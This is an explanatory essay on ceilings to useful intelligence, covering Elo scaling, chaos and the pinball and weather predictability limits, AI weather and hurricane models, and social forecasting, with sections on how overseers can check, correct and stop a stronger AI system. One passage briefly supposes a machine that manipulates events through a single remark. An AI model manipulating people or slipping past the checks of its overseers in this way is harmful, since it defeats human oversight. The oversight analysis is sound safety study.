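# Limits to Useful Intelligence and What They Mean for Human Oversight of AI

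## What a ceiling on useful intelligence is

The debate over limits to intelligence is about how much a mind far more capable than a human one could achieve with its extra ability. Its modern form goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so each machine could build a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Even such machines could not necessarily do whatever they liked, because some tasks leave no room for improvement and others depend on experiments that take months however clever the experimenter is. How much these limits constrain the machines matters a good deal to anyone who would have to supervise them.

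A ceiling on useful intelligence is a limit on what a system's intelligence can do, as distinct from a limit on how intelligent the system can become. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI systems that help to build their successors, Ord (2026) lists several points at which an AI's intelligence might stop rising, including the physical limits of silicon chips and a shortage of training data. Ord adds that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to gain knowledge, could lose a game in which the other side starts too far ahead, and might face prediction problems that nobody can solve. These last three are limits on useful intelligence, and they would hold even for a machine that had overcome every obstacle to becoming smarter.

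### Intelligence, performance and power

Intelligence here means skill at reaching goals through information processing. This definition follows the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who reviewed about seventy definitions and settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2017) treats this as a matter of prediction, with an intelligent agent learning from few observations which of its actions will best serve its goals. The definition does not require consciousness or good intentions.

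Performance is how well a task turns out, measured in units that suit the task, such as games won or patients cured. It depends on more than intelligence, so a brilliant doctor without drugs may perform badly. To separate intelligence from other influences on performance, Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, imagines two systems with the same accessible knowledge and the same computing budget. Each proposes a ranked list of hypotheses, and the more intelligent system is the one whose hypotheses do better in experimental tests. A system can also improve by gaining knowledge, such as from a better library, or by gaining control, such as from obtaining the passwords to a laboratory. Luuk uses "control" to mean the set of actions an agent is able and permitted to take.

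Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguish power from intelligence and argue that power matters more. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and point out that modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools. The example shows that power can grow enormously while brains stay the same, but not that intelligence contributes little, since somebody had to think up the tools. In the short essay *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) says human brain power is arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilization.

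*Returns to intelligence* are how much performance on a particular task improves when the agent doing it becomes more intelligent, other things equal.

### Three shapes of the curve

We can draw a graph for a single task, with intelligence along the bottom and performance up the side. The return to intelligence at any point is the steepness of the curve. The *ceiling* is the best performance that any agent could reach with the given information, time and physical means. The *headroom* is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling.

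AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses games to illustrate how much room there is to outperform humans at different tasks. Tic-tac-toe leaves none, because almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw, and no machine can do better against a player who has learned it. Chess leaves plenty, as computers have shown since 1997. In pinball, the ball's path after a few bounces depends on differences too small to measure, so neither a person nor a machine can plan far ahead. But a ceiling on one part of a task, such as planning, does not necessarily set the ceiling on the whole task. A machine might still outscore a person at pinball by reacting faster, or by keeping the ball away from the parts of the table where its motion is most chaotic.

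The curve for tic-tac-toe rises to a hard ceiling and stays flat. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found a curve of this shape for language models, using a game called Counting-to-21. Two players take turns counting upward by one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The perfect strategy is to land on 1, 6, 11 and 16. A player who lands on one of these can always reach the next, and finally 21, by counting five minus the number the opponent just counted. The researchers asked models of varying general ability to write programs for the game and set the programs against one another. Skill at the game was flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability over a middle range, and went flat again once the models had found the perfect strategy. The weaker models fitted this pattern less closely, which may be because general ability was measured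 by a public ranking based on users' preferences.

Chess has a hard ceiling too, at least in theory. Hutter (2012) observes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that a player who searched every line to the end of the game would play perfectly, but that the search is too large to carry out. The ceiling for an agent with limited time and hardware is therefore somewhere below perfect play, and players can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

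That suggests a curve on which gains keep shrinking but never stop. Whether the total gain on such a curve has a limit depends on how fast the gains shrink. If each step adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first step. If the steps shrink more slowly, as in the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, the total can grow past any number. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers a case of rapid shrinkage in which a 10 percent increase in the intelligence of AI designers yields a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Together, these increases raise intelligence only about 21 percent above its starting point. With slower shrinkage, it could rise without limit. Evidence of diminishing returns therefore doesn't show how much improvement remains possible unless we also know how fast the returns diminish.

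*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that more computation brings diminishing returns in many practical affairs. According to the paper, more computation greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as theorem proving, coding and chess, but real-world domains have a limited supply of reliable information for making accurate predictions. This claim is at least as much about information as about reasoning. If it is right, a better reasoner with better data might do a great deal more.

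The curve can also go flat because something other than intelligence has run short. An input such as experiments or equipment is a *bottleneck* when its scarcity holds back output however much intelligence one adds. Luuk simulated an agent that looks for improvements by testing hypotheses one at a time. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random, so β stands for its intelligence. If a fraction r of the hypotheses would pay off, the chance that the next test succeeds is β + (1 − β)r. When r is one in ten, raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 lifts the chance of success from 0.19 to 0.91, nearly five times. Raising β from 0.9 to 1 increases it by less than a tenth, because an agent that already chooses well wastes few tests. Each test also takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. Even the agent that always chose best needed 902 units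 of time to finish when tests were slow, against 9.4 when they ran a hundred times faster.

Luuk's agent cannot design a quicker test, or one that answers several questions at once, though a clever experimenter might try that first. The model assumes that test time is fixed. The simulation therefore shows what follows from a bottleneck of this kind, but gives very little evidence of how common such bottlenecks are.

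On a graph, the plateau in Luuk's simulation looks like the hard ceiling of tic-tac-toe, and by the definition above it is a ceiling for the means available. We can tell them apart by supplying more of the other input, since faster tests would raise the plateau in the simulation but nothing would raise the ceiling in tic-tac-toe.

### Early views on where people stand

The first writers to take seriously the idea that intelligence might have an upper bound mostly doubted that people were near it. Chalmers allowed for "limits in intelligence space" but thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to one. Hutter used a formal measure of intelligence that does have a maximum, reached by a theoretical agent called AIXI that no computer could fully run. Hutter doubted that people were already near that maximum but would not rule it out. Sotala accepted that noise and complexity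 limit what anyone can predict about weather or societies, but argued that this does not imply humans are close to the limit.

Sotala's reply seems right, but while the existence of a limit does not imply that humans are near it, it does not imply that they are far from it either. Chalmers' point about evolution concerns minds, not specific tasks. Evolution may have left much room for better minds while physics leaves almost none for better long-range planning at pinball, so each task has to be examined separately.

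### Measuring a gap in skill

Comparisons between unequal players usually rely on Elo ratings, which come from chess. Only differences between ratings carry meaning; FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, calls the scale an arbitrary one in its regulations. The formula for the stronger player is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. A win counts as one point and a draw as half, as the Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* sets out, so the expected score equals the chance of winning only in games without draws. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A gap of 200 points gives the stronger side about 0.76, a gap of 400 gives 10/11 or about 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives about 0.99. Real chess comes fairly close: in 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points, according to ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*, the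 higher-rated players scored 88.2 percent.

The choice of scale can change the apparent shape of a curve. Ord explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo, which means that their odds against a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. In another of Ord's examples, a system's average time between failures rises toward infinity as its share of right answers approaches 100 percent. A claim of diminishing returns therefore means little without a unit, and the sensible unit is the one that matters in practice. For a contest between an AI system and the people guarding it, that is presumably the chance that the guards win.

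Elo ratings also don't show differences in general ability between players who have reached a game's ceiling. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, so their Elo ratings are equal even if one is a child and the other could design advanced computer chips. Engels and colleagues therefore use separate ratings for general ability and for skill at the particular game.

### Speed, numbers and quality

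The discussion so far has treated intelligence as a single quantity. Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), defines superintelligence as an intellect far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, and distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than animals that cannot learn certain things no matter how much training they get.

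Different forms of superintelligence suit different work. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the example of trying to find a fact on the internet quickly. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a little quicker than one. Large numbers of people help most when a job can be divided into parts.

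A ceiling on the quality of intelligence would not limit how fast minds run or how many there are. A machine can't play tic-tac-toe better than a careful child, but it can play a million games in the time the child takes to play one. Hutter argues more generally that once minds reach an upper bound on intelligence, they can differ only in speed and in the information available to them. Those differences could be large. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom notes that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one, and that each copy of a machine intellect could start out with everything its predecessors had learned. Chalmers expects that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would bring at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

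Narayanan and Kapoor think speed is irrelevant in most areas outside games like chess. They observe that where a task does demand superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and keep control of the whole. A reactor's operators understand the process well enough to automate it safely. It is much less clear whether the same arrangement would work when the fast part is itself a general reasoner whose plans need checking.

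### What an overseer has to do

Oversight is how people check, correct and if necessary stop an AI system. The overseer can be a person, a team, or a weaker AI system that people trust. Engels and colleagues call the attempt to have weaker systems supervise stronger ones *scalable oversight*.

An overseer has to judge whether outputs such as proofs, programs and plans are sound. It also has to anticipate how the system will behave, including in situations the system has not yet met, and intervene before the damage is irreparable. Narayanan and Kapoor describe established practices that serve these ends: auditing, which lets people foresee catastrophic failures, and monitoring, which lets people step in when a system behaves unexpectedly.

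Skill at one of these tasks does not guarantee skill at the others. Someone watching a strong chess program play a beginner can be confident that the program will win without being able to predict its next move. An overseer who knows what perfect tic-tac-toe looks like can easily judge a machine's play, but if the machine plays a million games a second, nobody can stop it before its next move. Slow experiments are a limit that helps the overseer, because they hold the system back and leave time to examine what it is doing. Chaos makes the system's long-range plans unreliable, but it may make it just as hard for an overseer to foresee where the system's actions will lead.

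The height of the ceiling is therefore not enough to tell whether supervising advanced AI would be safe or hopeless. That also depends on whether each proposed limit makes judging, anticipating or intervening easier or harder, and on how this changes as the gap between the system and its overseer grows.

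## Chaos and the limits of physical prediction

Pinball is a small example of a general limit that physics sets on prediction. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) introduces the subject through the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the situation of every object at one instant, and so could see the future as plainly as the past. Chaos theory explains why an intellect with almost perfect knowledge could still fall far short of Laplace's. In a chaotic system, very small differences in the starting state soon grow into large ones, a property called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Long forecasts fail even if the system's laws are fully known and involve no randomness, because nobody can measure the starting state exactly.

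### The horizon formula

Suppose a forecaster's measurement of the starting state is off by a small amount δ. In a chaotic system the error grows exponentially on average, so after a time t it is about

δ · e^(λt)

where λ is the growth rate, or Lyapunov exponent. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δ · e^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the time at which that happens:

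T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If Δ is as large as the system's ordinary variation, T is the *predictability horizon*, the time after which a forecast is no better than the system's long-run average.

Because of the logarithm, extra precision extends a forecast only slightly. If errors double every day, each tenfold improvement in measurement precision adds 3.3 days to the forecast, so a millionfold improvement adds only 20 days. If errors instead grew in proportion to time, a tenfold improvement would make the forecast last ten times as long.

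A more intelligent forecaster can reduce δ by building better instruments or making better use of their readings. It can also find useful questions that allow a larger Δ, such as whether next week will be wet rather than how much rain will fall on Tuesday afternoon. But λ is a property of the system, so a forecaster can change it only by acting on the system. The formula also assumes a perfect model. Real forecasters introduce new errors as they calculate, so they usually can't predict as far ahead as T.

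### Twelve bounces

AI Impacts applies this reasoning to a simplified pinball table with no friction or slope. Three round disks of radius R stand in a triangle, a distance L apart, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing among them. Let b be how far off-centre the ball is aimed at a disk, and θ the angle at which it strikes the surface. Then b = R sin θ, so a small error db in the aim produces an error dθ in the angle, with db = R cos θ dθ. The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, which doubles the error in its direction to 2dθ. By the time it has travelled the distance L to the next disk, it is off course by

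2L dθ = (2L/R) · db / cos θ

Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R. For disks of radius 2 centimetres that are 5 centimetres apart, 2L/R is five.

An error the size of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in twelve bounces, reaching 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the middle of a disk could miss it altogether. Putting λ = ln 5 per bounce into the horizon formula gives the same answer and shows how many more bounces could be predicted with better measurement.

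| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.01 millimetres | 4.7 |
| 1,000 times smaller | 9.0 |
| The size of an atom | 11.9 |
| A thousandth of an atom | 16.2 |

Measuring a thousand times more finely adds about four bounces, wherever one starts.

AI Impacts treats the size of an atom as the smallest possible error in the ball's starting position, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a more exact position means a less exact velocity. For something as heavy as a pinball, the principle allows a much smaller error. An 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second could in theory start with an error of around 10^−17 metres, which would make about 22 bounces predictable, though heat and rough surfaces would probably spoil the forecast sooner. The figure of twelve is therefore less exact than it looks, but the correction still illustrates the main point,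 because making the initial error ten million times smaller doesn't even double the number of predictable bounces.

### What chaos proves about intelligence

Heninger and Johnson generalize from cases like this to a superintelligence, which they define as a mind with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Some systems quickly amplify microscopic uncertainty until it affects things people care about. Even a superintelligence couldn't forecast such a system past the system's prediction horizon, so it couldn't make plans that depend on the details of what the system does after that. Chaos therefore limits some particular abilities of a superintelligence and of every lesser mind.

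The conclusion is narrower than the essay's title might suggest. Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks still leave plenty of room to improve on human performance. They also point out that much about a chaotic system can remain predictable. Nobody can predict where a pinball will be after thirty bounces, but it may be possible to predict how often it visits each part of the table, and a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such patterns. In harder cases, even these statistics can be impossible to predict, as when the long-run behaviour drifts unpredictably or depends on how the system started.

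Applying the argument to people is more speculative. Heninger and Johnson cite evidence that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though the same neurons behave regularly in other conditions. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. They acknowledge that it is unknown whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic uncertainty into different decisions. Nobody has measured λ for elections or wars, so the formula can't yet be applied to them.

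Weather is a much better test because it is chaotic, it matters, and forecasters have decades of records they can use to check both the theory and the newest AI systems.

### The two-week limit

The belief that weather forecasts can't reach much beyond two weeks goes back to the 1960s. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the figure to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. They found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolation from that rate suggested a limit of about two weeks.

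In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think that better measurements could not push the limit back indefinitely. Errors in small features of the atmosphere, such as gusts and thunderstorms, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as winter storms, and then spread to the larger scales. As measurements capture finer detail, the remaining errors are in smaller features and grow faster, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If these gains shrink quickly enough, their total is finite. This limit is stronger than the one the horizon formula implies, because with a fixed λ a small enough δ can make the horizon arbitrarily long. Meteorologists sometimes call this stronger limit the "real" butterfly effect.

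Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* with one of the best physics-based forecasting models, which divided the globe into cells about nine kilometres across. They ran ten forecasts from each of six start dates, giving each forecast a slightly different starting state. In one set, the differences were as large as the real uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, and in the other they were a tenth of that. After 10 to 12 days, the forecasts in the first set differed from one another as much as randomly chosen weather states. In the second set, this took 14 to 15 days.

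The growth of the errors closely fitted the equation

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

where ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum. The term α is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems, and β is the error that thunderstorms and other small processes keep feeding in. If β were zero, a perfect start would give a perfect forecast forever. With β above zero the error grows even from a perfect start, and the horizon is finite. When Zhang and colleagues put a starting error of one ten-billionth into the fitted equation, the curve was almost the same as for the tenfold reduction. By their estimate, halving today's initial error would add about two days of useful forecast and cutting it by nine tenths would add up to five, but after that there would be only hours or minutes to gain.

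The limit depends on what one wants to forecast. In the same experiments, features smaller than 200 kilometres became unpredictable in less than three days, and those smaller than 1,000 kilometres in less than ten. These figures describe how fast a model's forecasts diverge, so they apply to the real atmosphere only if small differences grow there as they do in the model. Zhang and colleagues found similar growth in a second model with three-kilometre cells, though they had the resources for only one pair of runs.

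### Forecasting past thirty days with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They looked for starting states that would lead GraphCast, a machine-learning model trained on decades of reconstructed past weather, to an accurate forecast. They began with the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere at some moment in 2020, ran GraphCast forward, and compared its forecast with what happened. They then calculated how each number in the starting state contributed to the error, adjusted all of the numbers slightly, and repeated this many times over longer and longer stretches of weather.

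They did this for 732 start times, two for each day of the year. The adjustments were about as large as the ordinary uncertainty in measurements of the atmosphere, yet they cut the ten-day forecast error by 86 percent on average and by at least 77 percent in every case. For 61 start times, the researchers fitted a longer period of 32 days. Forecasters usually call a forecast useful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal weather stays above 0.6, and these forecasts met that standard for 27.5 days. A statistically detectable advantage lasted until day 33.

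But these are hindcasts, forecasts of weather that has already happened, and the researchers used the known outcome to find each starting state. Vonich and Hakim say the result shows that a starting state leading to a good 30-day forecast exists, not that anyone could have picked it out at the time.

It is also unclear how much the adjustments bring the starting states closer to the truth and how much they compensate for GraphCast's own mistakes. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the same starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. The error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Some of the difference arose because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information. The researchers conclude that the adjustments combine real corrections with repairs specific to GraphCast. A sharper test might be to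 use the same procedure to make GraphCast predict weather that never happened. If small adjustments could do this just as easily, we would learn little about the atmosphere from GraphCast's success with real weather.

### Why coarse data makes for good forecasts

Another reason for caution is that AI weather models don't seem to contain the real butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that this is a large part of why the models forecast so well. The models learn from coarse data, typically snapshots of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours apart that leave out small and fast motions. They learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems without reproducing the rapid error growth the motions cause.

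The researchers tested this on Lorenz 96, a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, with 8 slow variables linked to 256 fast ones. They trained networks of the same design on records of the system that varied in completeness. The network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than the network trained on the complete record, and its errors grew about eight times more slowly. The network trained on the complete record behaved much more like the true system, including its butterfly effect.

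Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. Its four separate networks step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Run on its own, the 24-hour network made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for 2.0 days, and small errors grew much faster in the 1-hour network. This comparison is less clean than the one in the toy atmosphere because the 1-hour network feeds its output back into itself 24 times per forecast day, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up. The 1-hour network also generated fine detail that the real data barely contained.

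The effect is missing from other designs too. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts instead of a single one. All four struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors, although the test covered only one start date.

The butterfly effect still exists in the atmosphere even when a model leaves it out. Part of any forecast's error is *irreducible*, meaning that no method could remove it given the information available, and the rest comes from the forecaster's shortcomings. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, the AI models have reduced the avoidable part. That would explain why they beat physics-based models, but it would not show that the ultimate limit on prediction has moved.

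Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that errors in small motions may have only a weak effect on large ones in the real atmosphere. If so, the models' smooth behaviour would be realistic, and the true limit for large-scale patterns would be at least 30 days. The toy atmosphere counts against this suggestion, because its fast variables do control how quickly errors grow in the slow ones, but it may be a poor guide to the real atmosphere. The two-week ceiling is less secure than it seemed in 2019, but nobody has forecast individual weather systems a month ahead without already knowing what they did.

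### Hurricanes

Recent hurricane forecasts show how much prediction can still improve before it reaches a physical limit. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (August 2026) reports that, for tropical cyclones in 2023 and 2024, the company's AI model forecast path, strength and wind structure three days ahead as well, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead. The paper estimates that this gain would have taken about a decade at the previous pace.

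In live use during the 2025 Atlantic season, the model had the most accurate forecasts of storm tracks, ahead of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, according to *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), an article from the Florida television station Local 10. In September, the station's hurricane specialist, Michael Lowry, reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that the model had beaten the Hurricane Center's five-day track forecasts by as much as 30 percent across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6. Its forecasts of storm strength were roughly as accurate as the Hurricane Center's, and a method that blends several models and corrects their biases was more accurate than either. Another AI model, from the European forecasting centre, had predicted strength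 less accurately in 2025 than a simple historical average.

Part of this success remains unexplained. DeepMind's model predicts a storm's strength from data on a 28-kilometre grid, which the company describes as a hundred times coarser than what traditional models use. Forecasters had thought that such predictions required very fine detail. Hassanzadeh and colleagues' theory could help explain the good track forecasts, because large-scale winds steer a storm. It explains the strength forecasts less easily, because strength depends on small-scale processes around the storm's core.

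Five days is well inside the two-week limit, so none of these results conflict with it. Still, skilled people with physics-based models and decades of practice had fallen somewhat short of the best forecast the data allowed.

### Objections to the argument from chaos

People can't forecast the weather a month ahead, yet they have built cities and travelled to the moon. Chaos therefore doesn't prevent effective action in general, and the argument from chaos fails as a general case against powerful AI. This objection doesn't apply to Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that some abilities have ceilings. It does apply to anyone who concludes from those ceilings that a superintelligence could not do much more than people can.

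Another objection, from a commenter in a LessWrong discussion titled *You can't predict a game of pinball*, is that the pinball calculation describes a table with no player and so shows nothing about the limits of playing well. AI Impacts partly concedes this, noting that experts catch the ball on a flipper, bring it under control, and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. People similarly handle bad weather by building roofs, without forecasting every shower.

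A chaotic system can even be steered. Vibrating the pivot of a double pendulum fast enough can hold it upright, though its free motion is chaotic. In the pinball example, suppose a player can see the ball to within a hundredth of a millimetre and nudge it with equal precision after each bounce. The error grows about fivefold at each bounce and the player then cuts it back, so it stays near a twentieth of a millimetre however long the game lasts. Sensitivity also helps the player, because a tiny push has a large effect later.

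But steering also has limits. The player has to keep watching and nudging the ball, which soon leaves its intended path if the player loses contact. Nor can the player choose a single push to produce a distant result, because that requires forecasting what the push will do. Stories in which a machine says one odd sentence to set off a precise chain of events months later run into this problem, which a machine can avoid by staying involved and correcting its course as events unfold.

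The argument from chaos would be much stronger if people had already found most of the regularity in the world, leaving only noise for a better mind to work on. Nobody has shown that they have, and weather forecasting offers some evidence that they haven't. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall that Lorenz and others doubted whether forecasts learned purely from past data could ever be skilful, and that one estimate said 10^30 years of data would be needed. Today's models learned from about 40 years of data. The estimate assumed a cruder method, which searched the records for a day that closely resembled the present one. With a better method, researchers found regularity in the same atmosphere that the experts hadn't expected anyone to use. This doesn't show how much regularity is left to find in other fields, and some may have very little.

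### Checking plans that nobody can forecast

An overseer deciding whether to approve a system's plan can't predict its results past the predictability horizon. A more intelligent overseer couldn't either, and neither can the system, so a confident prediction of events beyond the horizon is a warning sign. This is one of the few cases in which a weak overseer can safely reject a claim from a much stronger system without following its reasoning.

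Chaos also narrows the gap between how far ahead an AI system and its overseer can predict. A system that measures a thousand times more finely than its overseer can predict only about four bounces further in pinball. In the weather experiments of Zhang and colleagues, measuring ten times more finely extended the forecast by at most five days. Within the prediction horizon, a system could still predict much better than its overseer, as the hurricane results show, and five days may be long enough to do a great deal.

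Frequent correction therefore matters more than approval in advance. If overseers can measure the system's state to within δ and can tolerate a deviation of Δ, the horizon formula gives a rough estimate, T, of the longest they can safely wait between corrections. Better monitoring lengthens T only logarithmically, so in a fast-moving system it may be wiser to invest in the ability to intervene quickly.

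Hurricane forecasters already work by repeated correction, revising their forecasts as new model runs arrive. The National Hurricane Center makes these changes gradually, accepting some loss of accuracy, because evacuations are hard to plan around a forecast that keeps jumping. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest overall track error, but its forecasts swung back and forth. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner and more steadily. This suggests that people can still add something to a model that beats them on average. Over the whole season, though, the center's five-day track forecasts were much less accurate than the model's.

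It is also unusually easy to learn which storm forecasters to trust, because their forecasts can be checked within days and compared across many storms. But when a single plan in a chaotic setting turns out badly, the plan may have been poor or only unlucky. Overseers would need a record of many similar decisions, with the probabilities the system gave beforehand, to tell the difference.

Correction fails when the damage is irreversible or comes before the next check. Someone who releases a dangerous virus can't take it back a week later. For actions like that, the only check is approval in advance, and overseers have to base it on how bad the outcome could be rather than on a forecast. They could also require a system to keep to the parts of a problem where results are predictable, as expert pinball players do. The system would perform somewhat worse, but overseers could check its plans.

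## Forecasting events and persuading people

People who forecast elections or coups have no laws comparable to those that govern the weather, so they rely on polls, precedent and judgment. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

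Their reason is that both areas have high irreducible error and trained people are already close to the limit it sets. They would make some allowance for minor human weaknesses, such as forecasters' overconfidence or persuaders' limited patience, but they don't say how much. The first claim can be true without the second. For example, elections may be very hard to predict while trained people still miss much of what is predictable about them.

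### Splitting the error

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 70 percent chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent always scores 0.25.

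Suppose the available information gives an event a probability q, and the forecaster says p. The expected Brier score is then

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is the irreducible error, which even a forecaster who says exactly q can't avoid. The term (p − q)² is the reducible error. If q is 0.7, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and someone who says 50 percent expects 0.25. Differences due to skill are therefore small compared with the noise.

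The size of the irreducible part depends on what the forecaster knows. If a kind of event happens half the time, a forecaster with no other information can expect a score of 0.25 at best. If someone then notices a warning sign that is present in half the cases, and the event follows 90 percent of the time with the sign and 10 percent of the time without it, the best expected score drops to 0.09, even though the events themselves haven't changed. The extra error was reducible all along if the sign was already in public records, but if someone had to collect that information, the error was irreducible until they did.

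### What large datasets left unexplained

Two well-known studies suggest that a lot of prediction error remains even with plenty of data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as school grades, eviction and material hardship for several thousand children and their families when the children were 15. The teams had thousands of facts about each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine. Accuracy is usually measured by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. The best R² for any outcome was about 0.2, only somewhat better than that of a simple four-variable model.

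Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how widely a post would spread on Twitter. They treat success as a mixture of luck and skill, where skill means the stable qualities of an item. If F is the share of the variation in success that remains among items of equal skill, no forecast based on skill can have an R² above 1 − F. Their best model used unusually rich data, including how identical content had done before, and still explained less than half of the variation.

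That could mean that the ceiling is low or that the model was poor. Martin and colleagues tried to tell which by simulating posts spreading through an artificial network, where they set all the rules and so could find the ceiling. Much better predictions were possible with perfect knowledge and posts of equal quality. But small errors in judging a post's quality, or slight differences in quality between posts, lowered the ceiling considerably. They concluded that the realistic ceiling for Twitter was not far from what they had already achieved, and that it was probably lower in social systems with scarcer data. This conclusion depends on how closely the simulated network resembles the real one.

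They also excluded what they call peeking, which means predicting the rest of a post's spread after watching how it starts. Peeking works much better than predicting in advance, because posts that start well tend to keep spreading. An AI system that could watch events closely and revise its forecasts would have this advantage, like the pinball player who nudges the ball after every bounce.

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to treating any such result as an upper limit on predictive accuracy. They split reducible error into three parts: missing or badly measured information about the cases, badly measured outcomes, and a model that fails to capture how the two are related. Removing all three would leave only true randomness, but nobody can tell when all three have been removed. The Fragile Families result shows what the teams could do with an ordinary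 social survey. Yan and Rahal say that newer work using administrative records and even children's essays is beginning to reach high accuracy.

This objection counts against Narayanan and Kapoor, who need to know roughly where the limit is to say that people are near it. But it doesn't support the opposite view, because a limit that nobody can locate might be just above human performance. Some of the information Yan and Rahal have in mind also doesn't exist yet, and an AI forecasting next month's election has to work with what it can find or gather by then. Other researchers are more hopeful about measuring the limit. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods of estimating it, partly to help people decide whether a better algorithm is worth the effort.

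If the ceiling is hard to measure directly, we can at least see whether better forecasters keep turning up.

### AI against superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts of world events. ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasting, compares AI systems with them on two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from records such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflict. Market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or post probabilities for them, and often concern one-off events. In July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first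 AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

Parity came sooner than most people expected. In a survey published that February, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports these figures and the respondents' doubts about what beating the baseline would mean. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question because it sells superforecasters' services, but the doubts are reasonable.

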